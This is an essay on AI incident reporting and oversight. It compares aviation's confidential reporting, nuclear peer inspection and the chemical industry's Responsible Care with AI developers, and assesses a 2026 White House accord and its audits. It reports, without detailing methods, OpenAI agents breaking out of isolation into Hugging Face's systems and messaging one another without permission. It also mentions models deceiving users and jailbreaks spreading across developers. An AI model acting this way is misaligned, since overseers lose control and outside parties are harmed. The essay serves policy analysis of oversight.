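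Reporting near misses and allowing independent investigations are harder to leave to companies. A developer can start doing both now, as OpenAI did when it invited METR and Redwood to investigate, but it will be most tempted to stay silent or narrow an investigation's scope when the findings would embarrass it. A company could reduce that temptation by naming its investigators in advance and letting them choose the dates and questions. Only a law could give investigators the right to see documents the company wanted to withhold.

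The safe harbour is the one recommendation that depends mainly on governments, because a company can protect the people who report to it but can't exempt itself from prosecution.

### Databases, rivals and outside researchers

Companies and researchers have several channels for sharing information about failures. The oldest public one is the AI Incident Database, whose founder argues that companies repeat one another's mistakes because the industry has no collective memory. He contrasts this with the aviation industry, which learned to study every accident. Such a collection requires very little from developers, and researchers can use it to spot patterns, test whether safeguards work, or estimate risks for insurers.

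But a public database can include only events that somebody has made public. Existing databases also focus on harm from AI products in use, so they are poorly suited to recording a near miss inside a laboratory. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025. Without one, a rise in reports could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that companies are becoming more honest, or that someone has changed what counts as an incident.

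Companies can share more sensitive information through the Frontier Model Forum. Members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to tell one another about flaws that could compromise safety, attempts to gain unauthorised access to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Hugging Face incident would plausibly fall under this agreement. A private warning in May that agents were getting around their isolation could have helped other developers check their own systems, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent one. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that details of how the agreement works were unclear.

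The Frontier Model Forum could make the agreement more credible, without revealing secrets, by publishing how many warnings its members exchange each year, how quickly they exchange them, and how many led someone to change something. It would also need a way to warn companies outside the forum, since a developer's agents may attack companies that are not members. The forum accepts in its brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, that managing frontier AI risks depends on getting timely information to the right people.

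Outside researchers find problems that developers miss or keep quiet about, as the wiki case shows. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that these researchers lack the protections and procedures that security researchers take for granted. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing a report to every developer it concerns. The shared system matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

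Developers could adopt the first two proposals at once. Many already pay for reports of security bugs, and according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one says it permits and encourages good-faith testing through such a programme. But a bug bounty may not cover a model that deceives its user or leaves messages for other agents. Companies could extend their programmes to that kind of behaviour and promise in writing not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules. The cost would be modest, covering some prize money and some staff to read the reports, many of which will be worthless.

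### Reports from staff

The people best placed to notice a near miss usually work for the developer. California's protection for employees who report serious risks doesn't cover contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to the analysis for the California Assembly. A company could promise contractors the same protection.

Legal protection for whistleblowers would probably not have helped in May 2026. There is no sign that OpenAI's staff were afraid to speak or that anyone ordered them to keep quiet. They saw something strange, but the information didn't reach the people who later had to decide whether to resume testing. A company needs an easy way to report strange events that aren't misconduct, someone who reads all the reports together, and a rule that anyone who files a report gets an answer. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026)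 reports that in September OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

There is little public evidence on whether such channels work at AI companies. Developers could publish the number of reports they receive, the median time to a decision, and how often a report led them to stop or change something. Very few reports would be a warning sign, given how many incidents the companies are now investigating.

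### Whether candour invites subpoenas

Companies have reason to fear reporting incidents. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and planned to make senior executives testify, according to Curi. In July those two were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping containment. A rival that had disclosed nothing could easily conclude that staying silent was safer.

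The two companies were likely targets for investigation anyway, because they had some of the most capable models and the most customers. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the FTC's investigation came amid scrutiny of incidents they had not disclosed. Consumer protection law is mainly about companies that mislead people, and a company that has described its failures accurately is harder to accuse of that than one that has hidden them. Other people may also reveal an incident before the company does, as Hugging Face and the researchers who found the wiki did.

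The fear is more justified for near misses that nobody else could discover. Reporting one creates a document that a regulator or an injured party can use against the company later, while there may never be a case if the company says nothing. Lawyers will often advise silence, and silence may be in the company's interest even if sharing the information would make everyone safer. The FTC also plans to send demands to other AI organizations. If those organizations include outside evaluators, companies may become more cautious about what they let evaluators see.

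European officials have tried to reduce the fear by stating that a report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This helps, but it gives companies no immunity. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that regulators protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith, which would give them a reason to keep reporting after the first uncomfortable case.

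A safe harbour would be better if it protected only the report and left the underlying conduct open to investigation. A regulator could not use OpenAI's account of its missed warnings as evidence against the company, for example, but could still pursue it with evidence from elsewhere, and Hugging Face could still claim compensation for the damage. If the safe harbour covered everything mentioned in a report, a developer could escape responsibility for reckless testing by reporting it promptly.

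## Voluntary safety programmes in aviation, nuclear power and chemicals

AI companies' safety promises are only a few years old, so nobody can yet measure whether they have prevented serious harm. Other dangerous industries have run voluntary programmes for decades, and researchers have studied three American ones in some detail. Pilots and other aviation staff report their own mistakes in confidence, and nuclear power companies inspect one another's plants. Both programmes have a good reputation. Some chemical companies adopted a code of conduct after a deadly accident, but they seem to have cut their pollution no faster than the rest, and perhaps more slowly.

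### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating in April 1976 to share such warnings across airlines.

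The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots had little reason to report their mistakes to it. The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports instead, according to the pilots' association AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The FAA helps to pay for the system, but NASA has no power to punish anyone who uses it.

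Each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it as proof that the person reported. It keeps no copy of the strip, deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original report. But NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

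FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what reporters get in return. Except in cases of crime or accident, the FAA won't use a report, or anything derived from it, to take action against anyone. If it learns of a mistake in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
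- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they should have become aware of it.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instrument, flies 500 feet too low and reports it that evening. A controller has also noticed and told the FAA. The FAA may record a violation, but a pilot with a clean record pays no fine and keeps flying. A pilot who flew low on purpose to save time would not get this waiver, although the FAA still couldn't use the report as evidence. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason, as well as a public-spirited one, to report and to keep the stamped strip as proof.

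NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. An alert goes to whoever can fix the problem. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport responded to one by promising to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway, so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for one in use. Another alert led the FAA to have a chart corrected. Reports also contributed to broader changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distracting activities at critical stages of a flight.

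NASA can't order anyone to fix the hazards reported to it, so the system depends on other organizations to act. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, found that the design of the airspace had posed an intolerable risk. Confidential reports can draw attention to such a hazard, but only the FAA can redesign the airspace.

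The number of reports is also a poor measure of how safe flying is. If pilots make 200 mistakes in a year and report 10 percent of them, NASA receives 20 reports. If they make only 100 the next year but report 40 percent, it receives 40, and the problem appears to have doubled when it has halved. The number also depends on how much people fly. It fell by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify what people report. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026), which covers a similar programme in business aviation, concludes that such data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented unknowable. The case for the system therefore rests on the many specific hazards that people fixed because of it.

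### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards across the industry. They feared that another accident at any plant could put them all out of business. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first in-depth study of the industry's self-regulation after the accident, describes it as a surprising success.

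As of 2010, INPO inspected every site about once every two years. A team of around 20 people spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other power companies just for that inspection. The team examined operations, maintenance, training and management, and watched staff deal with simulated problems. Borrowed staff gave INPO current expertise and took useful ideas back to their own plants.

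INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives and showed them everyone's grades. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services*, quote an executive from Rees's book who called this "management by embarrassment". By the executive's account, those with the best plants received praise and a plaque, while those with the worst sat through a frank discussion of their problems.

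INPO first tried to embarrass poor performers by sending its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of these reports and found them very tactful, because chief executives were nervous about how a blunt report might affect them. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, who later ran the institute, has said that confidentiality helps make its members accountable and led to more candid discussion. His account suggests that more publicity does not always help, though he was not a neutral judge.

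Two other bodies gave plants more reason to care about their INPO grades. The industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged lower premiums for better plants. It also required owners to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could close a plant. INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular sites.

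From late 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and staff were found asleep on the job. INPO inspected again, wrote to the chief executive of the plant's owner and met him in private, but the problems continued. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner produced a recovery plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it and criticised senior management so harshly that several executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO's private pressure had failed for years before the regulator closed the plant, although people in the industry remember the case as proof of INPO's power.

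World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO also persuaded some companies to close plants or delay starting them until they had resolved safety problems, which suggests that private pressure could work. William Reilly, who co-chaired the inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, called INPO a great success as a complement to government regulation, but not a substitute for it.

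American nuclear plants became more reliable. Taylor and Wolak report that they produced less than half their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91 percent in 2010. The risk of an unplanned shutdown fell faster after Three Mile Island than before, and it fell most at the plants where it had been highest. The plants also had no major accident between 1980 and 2010, but they ran for only about 3,000 reactor-years in that time. That is too few to rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a true rate of one major accident per 1,000 reactor-years, which would mean one a decade with 100 reactors.

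It is also hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC changed its oversight after the accident, experienced companies took over more plants, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping their reactors running. All the operators joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers had no non-members to compare them with. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether some inspections were rigorous enough and whether an institute that depends on industry money can be impartial.

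### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

A chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and badly damaged the chemical industry's already poor reputation in the United States. By 1990 only 14 percent of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30 percent a decade earlier. The main American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

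The codes required companies to work on particular areas but set no targets. A member had to keep reducing waste, for instance, but could choose how much and what kind, so it could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association, signed by its chief executive. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but it had never done so for failing to follow the codes when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000.

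King and Lenox could measure the results because American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They used the 1987 to 1996 reports from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each industry and year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

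Companies that joined were dirtier than average for their size and line of business, and they improved more slowly after joining. Each year they fell behind comparable non-members by 0.045 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely plants' scores vary), a small gap that adds up over several years. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between companies, a method that relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. They also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2, a difference that remained significant with the same controls.

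These results don't show that membership made companies dirtier. The companies that found it hardest to cut pollution may have joined in search of help, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, and looked for something that affected whether a company joined but didn't directly affect pollution at the plant in question. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, and its Louisiana plant would then become a member's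 plant too, although nothing in Louisiana had changed. The economists could then test whether plants that became members because of pressure elsewhere polluted less.

They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average, compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership cancelled out nearly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a smaller sample, they found no clear average effect in most tests and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in several. The estimate would also be misleading if companies under pressure in one place moved their dirtiest production to another. But the two pairs of researchers used quite different methods, and neither found any sign that the programme reduced pollution.

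### How members could do worse

Companies benefited from joining Responsible Care however they behaved. King and Lenox argue that membership worked like insurance, because a company accused of causing damage could show that it followed accepted practice. Membership also made companies look alike, so campaigners and regulators found it harder to identify the worst. A company that joined could therefore face less pressure and spend less on cutting pollution. Companies with the worst practices had the most to gain from joining, and nobody inspected members.

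The association's aims made this worse. Its members shared a reputation, which an association can protect by changing public opinion as well as factory practices. A fishing cooperative doesn't have this option, because publicity can't restore fish stocks.

The programme may have done better on accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a companion study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, covers events that killed someone or put several people in hospital, and its findings were more favourable to self-regulation. That would make sense, because companies already want to prevent explosions, which destroy their own plant and injure their own staff, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

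Until 2002 Responsible Care did not require independent certification. Both pollution studies cover only the years before this changed, so they can't show whether certification solved the problem, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes without it. Research on other voluntary pollution programmes is also inconclusive. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some economists find such programmes quite effective, while others find them useless or harmful. Certification removes an obvious weakness, since members no longer assess their own compliance, but there is much less evidence on the certified programme than on the earlier version, which failed.

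### Conditions for success

The table compares the three programmes with the situation of AI developers.

| | Aviation reports | Nuclear inspections | Responsible Care before 2002 | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members' claims | NASA analyses reports but doesn't verify them | Experts from INPO and other companies | Nobody outside the company | Mostly the company, with some outside evaluators |
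| Private reason to take part | Protection from fines and suspensions | Cheaper insurance and standing among peers | Better reputation | Mainly reputation |
| Who can punish bad conduct | The FAA | The NRC | The trade association, which expelled nobody | California and the EU, for some failures |
| Competition between members | Matters little, since individuals report | Weak | Strong | Very strong |

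The most important difference is that the aviation and nuclear programmes each operated alongside a strong regulator. Pilots report to NASA partly because the FAA could otherwise fine them. Power companies listened to INPO partly because the NRC could close their plants. King and Lenox, borrowing Rees's phrase, call this a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Responsible Care's members also had to obey environmental law, but no regulator enforced the promises that went beyond it.

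Inspection matters when a programme depends on companies behaving well. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can work without inspection because it only collects information, and a false report does limited damage if someone checks the hazard before spending money to fix it. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme called for costly changes but relied on members' own reports that they had made them.

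Three programmes are too few to prove any of this, especially as INPO had nearly every advantage at once. Responsible Care is also the only one that researchers could test against a comparison group, and it did badly. INPO might look less impressive after a similar test.

### How far AI developers meet them

Evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but no regular cycle of inspections covers all the leading developers. AI developers would struggle to copy INPO's practice of inspecting plants with staff borrowed from other power companies. Power companies mostly served different regions at regulated prices, so they lost little by showing one another how they worked. But a Google engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic could learn secrets worth a great deal to Google. Independent evaluators avoid that problem, and cost need not be an obstacle. INPO's budget for 2010 was about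 $99 million, less than Anthropic alone expects to invest in evaluation each year.

Private grading would cost even less. An evaluator could grade every developer's security and monitoring by the same standard and show the results to all the chief executives together once a year. Security would be a good place to start because companies can't discuss it freely in public. But the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could acceptably keep its grades confidential because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission heard about serious problems. If AI companies kept their grades private and no authority saw the worst ones, the public would lose information and get little in return.

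The authorities that back AI companies' promises are weaker than the NRC. The EU's AI Office comes closest, because it can order corrective measures. California's penalties are too small to deter a leading developer. No mutual insurer charges leading AI developers according to a shared safety grade, as the nuclear industry's insurer did with its members.

AI companies also have less reason to police one another than nuclear companies did. After Three Mile Island, the United States could replace nuclear power with coal or gas, so an accident at one company threatened the whole industry. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, which people regard as essential and where a scandal at one firm rarely threatens the rest. AI now looks more like banking. OpenAI released a much stronger model about six weeks after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a company can gain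 customers when a rival is embarrassed. A catastrophe might change that, just as the nuclear industry founded INPO only after an accident.

The aviation system would be easier to copy, with some changes. A government testing institute could take NASA's role if it stayed separate from the agencies that punish companies. The four conditions for a waiver would also carry over quite well. They could protect a developer that promptly reported agents exchanging messages without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in May 2026, but not one whose agents then broke into another company.

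Removing names from reports would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of airline pilots report every month, so a report without a name could have come from almost any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of an unusual incident could easily identify the developer to anyone in the industry. Developers would therefore have to rely more on legal protection. The recipient of the reports could also combine several into one warning, or tell other developers about the weakness without describing the event that exposed it.

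AI also has no equivalent of the compulsory pollution figures that exposed the failure of Responsible Care. If AI companies' promises were failing in the same way, with the most careless developers gaining the most from signing, outsiders might not be able to tell. King and Lenox point out that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. To make one possible for AI, governments could require every large developer, whether or not it had signed a voluntary commitment, to report a few figures each year using a common method. These might include how often its agents broke out of their permitted environment per million tasks, and how long staff took to notice.

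## The September 2026 White House accord

The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 calls for an outside auditor from the start. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme ran for more than a decade before it required outside certification. But the AI companies have set no date for finishing an audit, and the government has announced no penalty for failing one.

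President Trump published the text that day as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" in the first title refers to artificial intelligence, since Trump signed an order the same day replacing the old term with the new one (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

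### Four commitments and six signatories

Each company agreed to have:

1. **Internal controls** that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** with enough authority to check those controls.
3. **An outside auditor** to assess the company independently.
4. **Board oversight**, through an independent committee that reviews reports on the controls.

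The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Some reports list xAI as SpaceX or SpaceXAI because Elon Musk has merged it into his rocket company. xAI's signature is probably the accord's biggest gain in coverage, because the company was the only one of the six that had not signed the 2023 White House commitments, and it received an F in this summer's AI Safety Index.

Ten of the 15 companies that signed in 2023 didn't sign this time, and neither did Apple, which joined them in 2024. Most of them don't train frontier models, so their absence matters little. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon matters more, because both train their own models, sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services, and published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. All six signatories are American, so the accord doesn't cover Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

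The accord covers who inside a company is responsible for controlling its models and who checks their work, whereas the 2023 commitments mostly covered what companies would test, protect and publish. This new focus is a sensible response to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's staff saw several warnings but nobody connected them in time.

### What the accord leaves open

Duball reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms less kindly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was a start and would not be the only thing the companies did.

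The commitments are also loosely worded. For example, whether a company has broken the promise about hacking depends on what it intended. OpenAI intended its agents to hack during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but only inside an isolated environment. An auditor would need to know what OpenAI had allowed the agents to do before calling the break-in a clear failure of control, and a company that wrote its permissions vaguely, or afterwards, would be hard to fault. "Alignment" is even harder to audit, because researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

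The reported terms also don't settle which models an audit must cover. The Hugging Face agents ran mainly on a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so an audit limited to products on sale would miss the kind of model that caused the incident.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, when they met the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump set up in October. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the White House published that evening. The last column below describes what an outsider could check.

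| Date | Commitment | What would show that a company had kept it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The name of its head and the decisions it can stop |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and terms of work |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The published roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards, or an auditor's statement that they exist |
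| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee that will check whether the company is complying | A statement from the committee |

Only the roadmap clearly has to be public. A company could meet every other deadline without telling anyone outside the government. Outsiders who couldn't find a document would then not know whether the company had kept it private or had never done the work, as happened with the 2023 commitments.

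The last commitment is the weakest. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company that tries and fails has arguably kept its word. The committee's deadline is also the same day as the one for the internal standards, so at its first meeting the committee may have little to review except plans and the names of the people who will carry them out.

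OpenAI and Anthropic should be able to meet the December dates easily, because both already have outside evaluators on their premises. Anthropic could presumably name Accenture, which it is paying. Companies with no comparable arrangement will have to do more to meet the dates.

It isn't clear from the dates when to expect results. Suppose a company hires its auditor on 31 December and adopts its standards on 31 January. The auditor has to watch the controls for a while to learn whether they work, and not only whether they exist on paper. With six months of records and six weeks to write up the findings, the first report would arrive in mid-September 2027, almost a year after the signing. That is a reasonable pace for an audit, but companies now release much stronger models every few months. The auditor could publish a short report on the design of the controls in the spring and the full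 report later.

### What an auditor needs to reach a finding

An auditor compares what a company does with a standard, and can't reach a finding if the standard is too vague. Almost any response would satisfy a rule that staff will "respond appropriately" to serious alerts about the company's models. But if the rule requires staff to pause the activity within 30 minutes in at least 95 percent of cases, unless they can show that the alert is false, the auditor can draw a random sample of alerts, read the records and count how often staff met the rule. If they met it in 88 of 100 cases, the company has failed because it fell short of 95 percent.

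Under the accord, each company will write its own minimum standards. One company's clean report could therefore mean much less than another's, and a company could avoid a bad report by setting low standards. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers, not regulators, increasingly set the standards for their own systems. The six companies will all be writing their standards in the same few weeks, so they could reduce the problem by agreeing on a common minimum.

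Computer security has a working model in the SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls against the accounting profession's published criteria. Many businesses won't buy software from a supplier without one, though the law generally doesn't require it. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers how well they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. The accord doesn't distinguish between the two types, and a company that obtained only a Type 1 report could truthfully say that an auditor had examined its controls.

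The auditor also needs access to the evidence, including records that the company didn't select. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident, their first set of transcripts came from OpenAI's own search and had gaps. For the accord, an auditor would need alerts, logs of what agents did, a list of every model in internal use, and permission to interview the staff who run those models. Without the list, the auditor couldn't know whether the company had left a model out.

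Independence is harder to arrange, because the company chooses and pays the auditor. Listed companies also pay their financial auditors, but American law limits the conflict of interest. An audit firm can't sell certain kinds of consulting to a company it audits, and the partner in charge must hand over to another partner after five years. Congress wrote those rules in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, which had paid its auditor large consulting fees. The accord has no known equivalent, and the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI already work under various financial arrangements.

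A government body could write the standard and approve the auditors. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. However, its independence is now in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that had staked its reputation on the accord might not welcome a finding that a signatory had failed.

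Finally, somebody has to receive the auditor's findings. According to Duball, the board committee will review the company's internal progress reports, but these aren't an auditor's findings, and managers could in principle soften the summary the committee sees. The rules for financial audits are stricter. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and the board doesn't deal with it, the matter has to go to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one.

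The companies could adopt a version of both rules without a law. Each could let its auditor write directly to the board committee, publish a one-page opinion, and tell the government's testing centre about any failure the company hasn't fixed within, say, 30 days. Each could also promise to announce the dismissal of an auditor and to let the auditor reply. These terms would cost very little compared with the audit, and without them a company could quietly end an uncomfortable audit.

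### How a promise without a penalty can acquire force

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the most direct route to enforcing a voluntary promise. American law bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. This applies even to claims that the law didn't require the company to make. A company that advertised independent audits of its models but had never allowed one would risk an FTC enforcement action.

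The FTC has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of repeatedly sharing information that users had been told they could keep private. Facebook settled without paying a fine and accepted a legal order about its future conduct. The FTC later accused it of violating that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. Breaking a promise that carried no penalty of its own eventually led to a large payment, but only after eight years and a second offence.

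The same route would work less well for much of the accord. The FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to customers, and someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care whether a board committee met in January. Promises worded with phrases such as "will aim to" are hard to prove false. The December dates come from a White House statement, so a company that never repeated them to its customers could argue that it never promised customers it would meet them. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, although it can impose an order like Facebook's.

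The FTC also has to be willing to bring the case. Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that five days later he chose the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to help lead the new task force alongside the director of national intelligence. Ferguson attended the December meeting, so he knows what the companies agreed to, but he would be suing them over an accord that his own task force is trying to make work.

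In October, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards, the subjects on which these companies make the most claims. This shows that the FTC is at least willing to ask questions, but a subpoena only demands information, and the agency may find nothing to pursue. The task force has also used tougher language than the accord did. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force's 120 days end in the first half of February 2027, soon after the last of the accord's dates.

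California offers another route. If a large developer copies the accord's commitments into the safety framework that SB 53 requires, the state's Attorney General can enforce them. The six companies could do this now, and declining would suggest that a company did not intend to be firmly bound.

Investors can sue as well. A company that sells shares is liable for important false statements in its prospectus, even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's claims about its safety record, and Massey's new owner agreed to pay $265 million. Anthropic now faces this risk too, having gone public in November with a prospectus that warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But investors can only recover money they have lost, so they have no case if a broken promise never hurts the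 share price.

Large customers can act before any harm occurs. A bank or hospital that buys access to a model can demand the auditor's report and write the promised controls into its contract, much as software buyers do with SOC 2. The federal government could do the same as a customer, without new legislation. This would be an easy way to strengthen the accord, provided officials were willing to buy from another company if a developer refused.

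Staff are usually the first to know when a company has broken a promise. On the day of the signing, the New York Times, citing company emails, reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face incident. With a specific commitment, an employee in that position could point to a rule that managers had signed, without having to convince them that the risk was serious.

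Courts may also use a pledge as evidence of what a careful company should do. The plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face incident accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against unauthorised computer access, and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. That case doesn't depend on the accord. But if a signatory's model broke into someone's systems in 2027, the victim's lawyers would surely mention that the company had promised controls to prevent this and had considered them feasible.

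### Whether pledges displace law

The strongest evidence that the accord displaces law is the circumstances of its signing. On the same day, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill for mandatory review of AI models, which, unlike the accord, companies could not have declined. At the White House, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made a House task force's earlier legislative ideas obsolete.

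A pledge can displace law by making the problem look solved. Politicians can point to a signing ceremony, companies can ask for time to show that the pledge works, and attention can move on before anyone knows whether it does. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that treating voluntary rules as permanent could produce a decade of commitments without enforceable accountability.

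Still, the timing doesn't prove that the accord stopped the bill. Trump already opposed legislation and Congress was at an impasse, so the bill would probably have failed anyway. Better evidence would be senators dropping their support for mandatory review because of the accord.

How much displacement matters depends on how likely a federal law was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good law would do five units of good and the accord does one. If the accord cuts the chance of a law from 20 percent to 10 percent, the expected loss is half a unit, and the accord is still worth having. If it cuts the chance from 60 percent to 30 percent, the expected loss is one and a half units, which is more than the good the accord does. In September 2026 the chance of a federal law looked low, so the accord could displace little in the short term. It would do more damage if it were still the main reason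 for inaction after the politics had changed.

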